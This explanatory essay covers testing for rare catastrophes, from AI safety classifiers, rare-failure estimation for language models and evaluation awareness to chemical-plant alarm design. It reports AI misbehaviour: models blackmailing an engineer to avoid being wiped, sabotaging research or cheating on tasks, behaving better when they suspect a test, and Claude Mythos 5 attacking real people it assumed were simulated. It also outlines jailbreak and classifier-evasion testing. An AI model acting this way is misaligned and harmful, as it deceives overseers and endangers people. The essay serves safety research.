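Language model developers now use similar classifiers with far fewer false alarms. Training for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, introduced in early 2025, starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which might allow questions about household chemicals but not about chemical weapons. A language model turns the list into many invented requests and answers. It also translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. One classifier learns from these examples to recognise forbidden requests and another to recognise forbidden answers, so the developers don't have to wait for a real request from someone building a weapon.

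In Anthropic's early tests, 86% of a set of invented jailbreaks worked on an unprotected model and 4.4% worked on one protected by classifiers. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

A success rate of 4.4% is still high, because a determined attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success. The figure also comes from invented attacks, some of which were probably similar to the classifiers' training examples, whereas a real attacker can think of something new. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels.

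Finding new attacks has since become more automated. Ziegler and colleagues had tried to train a language model as an attacker and failed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out in February 2026 to build a method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. It considered the goal met on 6 October. This system resembles Christiano's adversary, except that it attacks a filter instead of an agent.

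### Teaching cases or teaching reasons

Unlike a classifier, which only has to recognise a forbidden subject, a model that acts by itself must also behave well in situations that nobody listed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far training carries over to such situations, mostly using Anthropic's older Claude models.

Their tests were invented dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the model reads emails revealing that an engineer is about to wipe it and that the same engineer is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Others offer it a chance to sabotage a competitor's research or frame somebody for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of invented material and measured how often it took the wrong action. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

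| Additional training | Amount | Wrong action taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

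The advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much material modelled on the test, even though they were much less like the test. In the conversations, the user had the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it, whereas in the test the model had to act.

The difference was clearer in a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train on near-copies of a test, because the model stops failing the test without becoming much safer in general. Evaluators then lose a sign that the model may still misbehave in other situations.

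The researchers also trained models on invented documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

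Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on its original training text when its safety training has a gap, and that text includes plenty of science fiction about treacherous machines. Training on new documents and stories can change what the model treats as normal behaviour for an AI. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had trained on first. This is another case of underspecification, in which the documents helped to settle what the later examples left open.

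### How reliably does it carry over?

In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents designed training to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This shows that a correction for a known failure can carry over to new tests and models, but in every case someone had already identified the failure and built a way to measure it.

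Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, about the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported their results.

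The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training generalised poorly, and their success depended on details that would have been hard to guess. The advice data went through several rounds of drafting and revision, and in the last round a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of wrong actions rose from about 1% to 19%. The researchers also say they don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations for teaching the constitution.

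Invented material can therefore improve behaviour in different situations, but developers can't yet predict when it will, so they have to test the result each time. They can't run the most important test, which is to see how the model behaves in a real catastrophe. They also can't rely on screening the training material, because *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data that pass a screen can still teach a model to misbehave.

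### What the inventor leaves out

Invented catastrophes cover only the dangers that people or programs can come up with. If T2's owners had invented accidents for training, they would probably have described sodium meeting water, hydrogen catching fire or a leaking pipe. These examples might have made a controller safer, but none involves a second reaction at 390°F. Classifiers trained from a written list of dangers have the same weakness, because a language model can produce a million variations on the listed dangers without adding a new one.

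Teaching principles may help with some cases the list leaves out. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong may also refuse to forge a signature, even if no example mentioned forgery. But the model still has to recognise that something is wrong, and good principles would not have helped anyone at T2 do that.

Using several different attackers also helps. The Redwood researchers' own attacks exposed failures that the contractors' attacks had not. The benefit is smaller if the attackers overlook the same dangers, as may happen with two language models trained on much the same text or two hazard-study teams with the same training.

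### Can the judge recognise a catastrophe?

Someone also has to label the invented cases correctly. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries in stories because non-experts could recognise them. Reddy and colleagues point out that users may be unable to judge a plan for running a city's public transport or a long series of drug treatments, where the harm may become clear only much later.

Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. This worked even less well than simply keeping the examples of proper behaviour. The researchers think the preference model had a poor sense of how an AI should act in such dilemmas.

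Training can also make a judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose a judge rejects 98% of the catastrophic transcripts in a sample, but the other 2% all involve the same kind of concealed harm. Training will steer the agent away from everything the judge rejects, while concealed harm goes unpunished and may even earn reward. Most of the remaining catastrophic behaviour will then be the kind the judge misses. Because the 98% was measured before training, it doesn't show how well the judge will recognise catastrophic behaviour in the trained agent.

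The problem grows with the agent's abilities, because a very capable system might do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive to a person. Christiano proposed that the judge be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. Developers would then have to trust the AI systems on the team, which may need safety training of their own.

### When the danger is real

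*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could succeed if it went against its developers. Developers can't safely train on these situations, because doing so would give an untrusted model a real opportunity to do damage. They train on imitations instead, and hope that good behaviour carries over to the real situations.

A model may respond to signs that a scenario is invented. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated their dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story, and found that it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A test may therefore overstate the danger if the model misbehaves because it takes the test for fiction, or understate it if the model behaves well because it recognises a test.

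Developers can make the imitations more convincing, but some situations are hard to fake. A few emails about a power company are easy to write, but it is much harder to build a fake power grid that responds correctly whenever a model opens a switch, checks the readings and compares them with the day's news. A model that can do more can also check more, and the situations that are hardest to imitate may include those in which it could do the most harm.

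*Returning to ARC* raises the further difficulty that a model might behave well only to earn reward, or to hide its aims until it has a chance to act on them. Such a model would already do what its developers wanted during training, so training based on behaviour would have nothing to penalise. An invented catastrophe could expose the model only if the model mistook the opportunity for a real one.

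## How can an evaluator estimate the chance of a failure never seen?

An evaluator can measure a one-in-a-million failure without running many millions of ordinary tests. Nobody gets hurt in a simulation, so the evaluator can make the failure happen far more often than normal and then correct the estimate for the increase. The same approach works for a language model, which evaluators can run as many times as their budget allows.

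### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling draws test conditions from a distribution, called the proposal, that makes failures more likely. It then weights each draw by its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the proposal.

Suppose a simulated reactor explodes only if three valves fail in the same batch, and each valve independently fails one time in 100. The chance of an explosion is 0.01³, or one in a million. The evaluator raises each valve's failure rate to 21.5%, so all three fail in about 1% of simulated batches. Each explosion then has a weight of 0.000001/0.01, or 1/10,000. In 10,000 batches there are about 100 explosions, and the estimated rate is

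100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1/1,000,000

Chance variation in the number of explosions would usually move this estimate by no more than 20%. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million batches to produce 100 explosions.

The correction is right on average only if the proposal can produce every kind of failure that could really happen. Suppose contaminated raw material, not the valves, causes the explosion, again in one batch in a million. A proposal that changes only the valves leaves contamination as rare as before, so 10,000 batches will almost certainly contain no explosion and the estimate will be zero. If the evaluator assumes that any explosion would have had a weight of 1/10,000, the rule of three gives a ceiling of three in 100 million, which is 33 times lower than the true rate.

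A proposal can also make the real failure rarer. If contamination occurs in only one simulated batch in a billion, an explosion has a weight of 1,000. About one study in 100,000 would contain an explosion and give an estimated rate of 10%, and the rest would give an estimate of zero. These estimates average to one in a million, but no single one is useful. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the proposal produces plenty of other failures.

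No proposal can find a failure that the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulation based on T2's laboratory batches would have left out the second reaction.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Another method, splitting, divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly likely. Suppose a simulated mixture starts at 80°C and explodes at 140°C, and one in ten of the runs that reach each 10-degree mark goes on to the next. Getting from 80°C to 140°C takes six steps, so the chance of an explosion is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

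The evaluator starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of the hundred or so that reach 90°C. The next 1,000 runs start from those saved states, with new random events, and about a hundred of them reach 100°C. After six rounds the evaluator multiplies the six measured fractions to estimate the chance of failure. If all 6,000 runs were independent, the estimate would have a typical error of about 23%, and ordinary simulation would need about 18 million runs to match it. The real error is somewhat larger, because many of the later runs descend from the same few early ones.

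Splitting needs a score, such as temperature, that shows how close a run has come to failure. Splitting works poorly if the last step before failure is abrupt. For example, if a second reaction starts without warning at 95°C, runs that reach 90°C may look no more dangerous than the others.

### Learning where the failures are

Both methods require some idea of what leads to failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to provide this. One of their test systems, a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after nearly 300,000 training episodes. They recorded only whether it fell in each episode, so there were no intermediate stages to use for splitting and far too few falls to train a predictor on.

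The researchers therefore used records from earlier in training, when the humanoid fell much more often. They trained the network on these records to predict the chance of a fall, f, from the starting position and the stage of training. To find a failure, the evaluator generates many starting positions and tests the one with the highest f. To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator accepts each random starting position with probability √f and gives each accepted position a weight proportional to 1/√f. A position with a predicted risk of 1% is accepted 10% of the time, and one with a risk of 0.01% is accepted 1% of the time. Uesato and colleagues proved that accepting positions with probability √f minimises the estimate's random error if the predictions are correct.

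They also tested a simulated racing car. The table gives the number of episodes needed, with median figures for the searches.

| Task | Ordinary testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash by the car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one fall by the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the car's crash rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid's fall rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |

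The predictor helped much more with finding a failure than with estimating the failure rate, because an evaluator can stop searching after finding the easiest failure but has to account for all failures to estimate the rate.

The predictor also helped the researchers choose between systems. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid. In ordinary testing, 36 never fell, so the results could not rank them. Using the predictor, the researchers selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by ordinary testing.

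All this assumes that the finished system fails in much the same way as its earlier versions. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new one, the predictor will select the wrong situations to test. Repeating only the situations that caused failures in training is riskier still. One humanoid had learned to handle all of them but still fell in others. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But ordinary tests are likely to miss rare failures.

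### Rare answers from language models

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates how often a model will fail on a fixed prompt by sampling answers from a proposal, a second model that is more likely to fail. The evaluator weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Both probabilities can be computed exactly because a language model calculates a probability for every token.

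Long answers make the weights unstable. If the proposal makes each token of a 100-token harmful answer 10% less likely than the original model does, the answer has a weight of 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. Such an answer will rarely appear, but when it does, it will outweigh the rest of the sample.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling only from the original model and using a form of splitting. As the model writes, the algorithm uses the model's internal state to identify partial answers that seem to be heading for the failure, and samples more continuations of those. For example, suppose two of 100 partial answers look dangerous. The algorithm could continue each of them 25 times, giving each continuation a weight of 1/2,500 instead of 1/100. If five of the 50 continuations end in the failure, the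 estimated rate is 5/2,500, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues found that the method made estimates more efficient and reliable for both small and large models.

Other papers also adapt existing methods. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) draws on statistical physics and computational chemistry, where researchers have long studied rare events. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a three-step method, named in its title, for models that have had additional training.

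### Searching for inputs or looking inside

An evaluator may also want to know how often inputs of any kind will cause a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this at the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to estimate the chance of catastrophe from the numbers inside a model. They fed random sequences of tokens to very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and defined a failure as the model choosing one particular token next.

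To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would probably never produce the target.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the target token more likely. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. The better of these splits the model's final internal state into two parts and assumes they vary independently. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually high. In 1,000 runs, the first part is unusually high twice and the second three times, but never both in the same run. Pairing the first part from every run with the second part from every run gives a million combinations,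 six of which produce the target, so the estimate is six in a million.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method that split the internal state. The simpler extrapolation method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton still consider the internal methods promising, because some failures are almost impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so a search would estimate that output's probability as zero. But anyone who knows how the function behaves can estimate it as 1/2²⁵⁶. A search could also miss misbehaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret code.

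*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found problems with both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often failed to find a single input that worked, so it estimated a probability of zero. The method that splits the internal state tended to give estimates that were too high, because the two parts were uncorrelated but not independent. The paper's alternative is again a form of splitting, which multiplies the probabilities of reaching successively higher scores.

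Estimates of zero are also awkward to grade. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where a lower score is better. An estimate a thousand times too high scores about 6, and one a thousand times too low scores about 992. An estimate of zero has no score at all, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator studying a real catastrophe has no true probabilities to fit, so the published scores probably flatter the methods.

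The experiments are also far from real use. The inputs were mostly nonsense, and developers could block a single dangerous token, whereas the failures that worry people involve long answers or a series of actions.

### Forecasting from the worst results of a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models and more realistic requests. A model can give different answers to the same query, so they give each query an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces the harmful behaviour on any one attempt. Even when every answer in a test was safe, these probabilities can show which queries were most likely to produce the harmful behaviour.

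They convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores, the share S of queries that score above ψ should follow

ln S = aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so

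ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back into a probability p gives the forecast for the worst of n queries. In this model, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same factor, for example 2.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

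An evaluator who tried each of 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that causes a failure about one time in seven.

Many slightly risky queries can add up as well. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they measured the chance that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly even when it was tiny. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. On average, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50, versus about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor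 of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, the typical error was a factor of 20. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts in that experiment were also right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

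The method also worked for multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The evaluators varied the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no test prompt had made the bad choice the more likely one. But a model that picks a bad answer to such a question may not act that way in practice.

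An error by a factor of 50 may still be small enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-1,000 risk. A bigger worry is that people send popular models billions of queries, while Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond their test. If one query in a million contains a phrase that reliably gets round the safeguards, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include it, and the ten highest scores will not reflect it.

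The forecast also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to predict the number of failures. The predictions changed with the definition of failure, because the broader definitions included outputs such as gibberish. An evaluator forecasting catastrophes therefore needs a definition that excludes harmless mistakes.

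### From a bad answer to a disaster

A model's instructions for an attack cause harm only if somebody wants to attack, follows them and gets past the defences. Risk modellers put a number on each of these steps and multiply the numbers. In 2025 Murray and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit SaferAI, published a method of this kind for AI. It starts with the risk without AI, and experts then estimate how much a model's results on particular benchmarks should change each number.

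Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four cyberattacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of attempts succeed. That makes two successful attacks a year, and if each does $5 million of damage, the expected annual damage is $10 million. If experts think a new model would raise the three rates to 60%, 40% and 20%, then 4.8% of attempts succeed and the expected damage rises to $48 million. In practice the experts give ranges, and a computer draws values from them many times to show how uncertain the total is.

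*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe the remaining obstacles to such models. Most current risk models assume that the estimates for different steps are independent. This is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

Assuming that the steps are independent can make the risk look much too small. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts think a model's chance of success at each step is either 10% or 50%, with both equally likely. The average is 30%, so treating the steps as independent gives a 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if the model is either weak at every step or strong at every step, that chance is the average of 0.1⁵ and 0.5⁵, which is 1.6%, more than six times as high. Modelling these connections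 properly is hard because ten estimates have 45 pairs that could be related.

Modellers can also work through only a few scenarios, and leaving out the rest makes the total too low. Jackson and colleagues therefore say that many current risk models may give only lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to add first, but an evaluator needs an upper bound to show that a model is safe enough to release.

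The estimates are also weak. Few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. Some researchers have used language models to stand in for experts, and the models' answers often agree with those of human experts. But this agreement is limited evidence when the human experts disagree with each other, and using language models to judge the danger of language models is somewhat circular.

The hardest problem is checking the result. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing the parts that can be tested. For example, researchers in an uplift study measure how much better novices do at a task with a model's help, and can compare that improvement with the experts' estimate for that step. Several groups could also model the same risk separately. If their totals differ but they all rank the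 same safeguard first, a decision-maker can still use that agreement.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government already requires insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. People could compare and criticise the resulting rough estimates, but couldn't check them against events.

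### When the model recognises the test

Any estimate from tests can be precise and still wrong if the model behaves differently in ordinary use.

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model.

A model that notices a test may not behave differently, but in the worst case it would behave perfectly whenever it suspected one. Suppose such a model suspected a test in 95% of 10,000 trials and never failed. Only the other 500 trials would be evidence about its behaviour when it suspects nothing, so the rule of three would give a ceiling of 0.6% on its failure rate in that situation, instead of 0.03%. Importance sampling would not help, because it can only reweight failures that occur.

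There is some evidence on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Although this was a few days' work on one task and peralice calls it very tentative, the roughly fivefold drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

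Anthropic looked for this effect inside its models. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the internal evidence suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced one of its choices, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An evaluator needs that information to correct the test results.

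The usual fear is that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. A model can also do harm because it wrongly believes that nothing is real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated.

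Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspected a test, since that suspicion may be why it behaved well.

### Tests that a model cannot tell from use

As one remedy, Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from queries in earlier usage or a small trial release, so that the test has the same mix of requests as deployment and fewer signs of being artificial. This should work well for common requests, but less well when users change their behaviour in response to a new model, as attackers do. Past usage also contains few situations in which a model could cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator who adds one may make the test look artificial again.

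AISI instead builds realistic settings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. To judge how far to trust the result, they also tested whether the models could tell the simulation from real deployment. AISI has since expanded these tests and used them on pre-release versions of newer Claude models.

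Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested can itself raise the suspicion. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) instead describes a simple classifier trained to detect the suspicion from the model's internal numbers. Evaluators can also alter those numbers, a technique called steering, to suppress the suspicion and see whether the model behaves worse. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, says that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals for this kind of work. Steering may change more than the suspicion, so its results need careful interpretation.

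Outside evaluators have often seen a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they should work inside the company throughout development, partly because models can recognise tests and partly because a model can do serious harm inside the company before its release.

Wu and Hilton propose a more ambitious solution. The evaluator would define a distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model might encounter in use, then estimate the chance of catastrophe across that distribution. A model that recognised every ordinary test could still be caught, because the estimate would also cover the situations in which it would stop behaving well. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

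The probabilities can be so small that they are difficult to estimate. Suppose the situations that matter make up one part in 10¹² of the range. To show that the model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of them, the evaluator would have to show that the overall chance of failure is below one in 10¹⁵. Wu and Hilton's experiments used models with at most four layers, and the rarest outputs had a probability of about one in 10⁹.

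Evaluators can also keep estimating the risk after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among users' queries, and using the same curve to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. Real queries contain fewer signs of testing for the model to recognise. But the model is already in use by then, so the forecast helps only if somebody acts on it before the failure happens.

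## How should an alarm be designed for an event that has never happened?

An alarm is a signal that a named person or system must take a defined action within a limited time. When an event has never happened, engineers design its alarm by working out how the event would begin, how fast it would develop and what somebody could do to stop it.

### What counts as an alarm

Chemical plants use three closely related documents to design alarms. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation issued an American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted it into an international standard, IEC 62682, whose current edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

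Under the international standard, an alarm tells the operator about a fault or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message about a normal event, such as "pump stopped", should therefore not be an alarm, according to *Alarm Management* (2021), a guide from the engineering company ABB. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also calls for every alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time to carry it out.

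A team reviews each proposed alarm and records the reasons for it, a process called rationalisation. The team can do this for an event that has never happened, because the entries can come from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and a heat balance. Here is how a record might look for a reactor that normally runs at 150°C, has a dangerous second reaction at 190°C and warms by 3°C a minute if its cooling stops.

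| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | Cooling water flow falls below half its normal rate |
| Possible causes | The supply valve sticks shut; scale blocks the pipe; the drain valve sticks open |
| Consequence if nobody acts | The mixture reaches 190°C and the second reaction starts |
| Required action | Stop the feed and open the backup water supply |
| Time available | (190 − 150)/3, or about 13 minutes |

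If the team can't name an action, or if the action takes longer than the time available, the signal should not be an alarm. Until the 1970s engineers had to be selective because every alarm took up space on a control panel and somebody had to justify it, but with modern software an engineer can add one with a click.

### Working back from the limit

Like a safe operating limit, a temperature alarm for the same reactor needs a margin equal to the rate of rise times the response time. If the limit is 190°C, the temperature rises 3°C a minute and the response takes 10 minutes, the alarm must sound by 190 − 3 × 10 = 160°C.

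The ten minutes end when the temperature stops rising. An operator might need one minute to notice the alarm, five to find the cause and two to open the right valve, and the cold water might take two more to have an effect. If the plant also has an automatic trip, which stops the process without an operator, ABB counts the operator's time only until the trip acts. With a trip at 184°C, the alarm would have to sound by 154°C.

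This calculation assumes a steady rise, but a runaway reaction speeds up. With a θ of 10 K, as in the earlier heat balance, and no cooling, a mixture warming by 3°C a minute at 160°C reaches 190°C in just over three minutes. To give the operator ten minutes, the alarm would have to sound at about 149°C, which is below the reactor's normal temperature.

Even with a steady rise, the normal operating temperature may be too high for an alarm to work. If the reactor normally runs at 165°C, an alarm at 160°C sounds all the time and operators learn to ignore it. Moving the alarm to 170°C stops the false alarms but leaves operators less than seven minutes to act. The plant therefore can't rely on an alarm and needs an automatic trip. A trip that takes effect within one minute could be set as high as 187°C.

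T2 would have had a similar problem. Its mixture normally ran about 22°C below the temperature at which the second reaction started. Even if an alarm had sounded as soon as the mixture rose above its working temperature, an operator would have had ten minutes before the second reaction only if the mixture warmed by less than 2.2°C a minute.

An operator may fail to respond to an alarm even with enough time, so an alarm is given only the limited credit described earlier. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* calls for more documentation, training and testing for alarms that protect against major accidents than for ordinary ones. Some plants have no such alarms. At Givaudan, for example, neither safe operating limit had one.

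### How many alarms can one person handle?

An operator dealing with one alarm has little attention left for the next. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (Institution of Chemical Engineers Safety Centre, 2021) estimates that it takes about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading start to return to normal. The target is therefore about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. ISA Interchange, the International Society of Automation's blog, puts the most an operator can manage at about 12 an hour, but notes that not everyone agrees with such figures.

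An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in a flood. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives figures showing that typical plants have been far from these targets.

| | EEMUA's recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
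| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

On 24 July 1994 an alarm flood contributed to an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A lightning storm disturbed the plant that morning, and a valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. The plant kept pumping flammable liquid into a vessel that had no open outlet. About five hours after the disturbance began, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe in the flare system and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

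In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, the operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. Most alarms in the system were high priority, so the priorities did little to help the operators find the ones that mattered. ABB cites the accident as a reason to keep high-priority alarms rare, and recommends that about 5% of alarms be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

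An alarm for a catastrophe will probably sound for the first time during an alarm flood, because whatever sets it off will set off many others too. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset. *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) blames nuisance alarms, alarm floods, poor displays and too little training for making operators likely to fail. It is much less common for an operator to know what to do and then turn the wrong valve. So even a well-designed alarm may fail because of the other alarms sounding with it.

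Plants can greatly reduce the number of alarms. ABB reports that a gas plant in Egypt cut its rate from 400 alarms in ten minutes to eight, and its shutdowns from 25 a year to six. ABB led the redesign and gives no comparison with similar plants, so other changes may explain part of the fall in shutdowns.

### Known causes or anything unusual?

An alarm on a known cause gives the earliest warning. In the example reactor, the flow alarm sounds as soon as the cooling water fails, more than three minutes before the temperature alarm, and the operator knows what to fix. But the flow alarm does not sound if the mixture overheats because somebody added the wrong raw material. The temperature alarm covers both cases. A one-class detector, which flags anything unlike normal operation, may also catch causes nobody has thought of.

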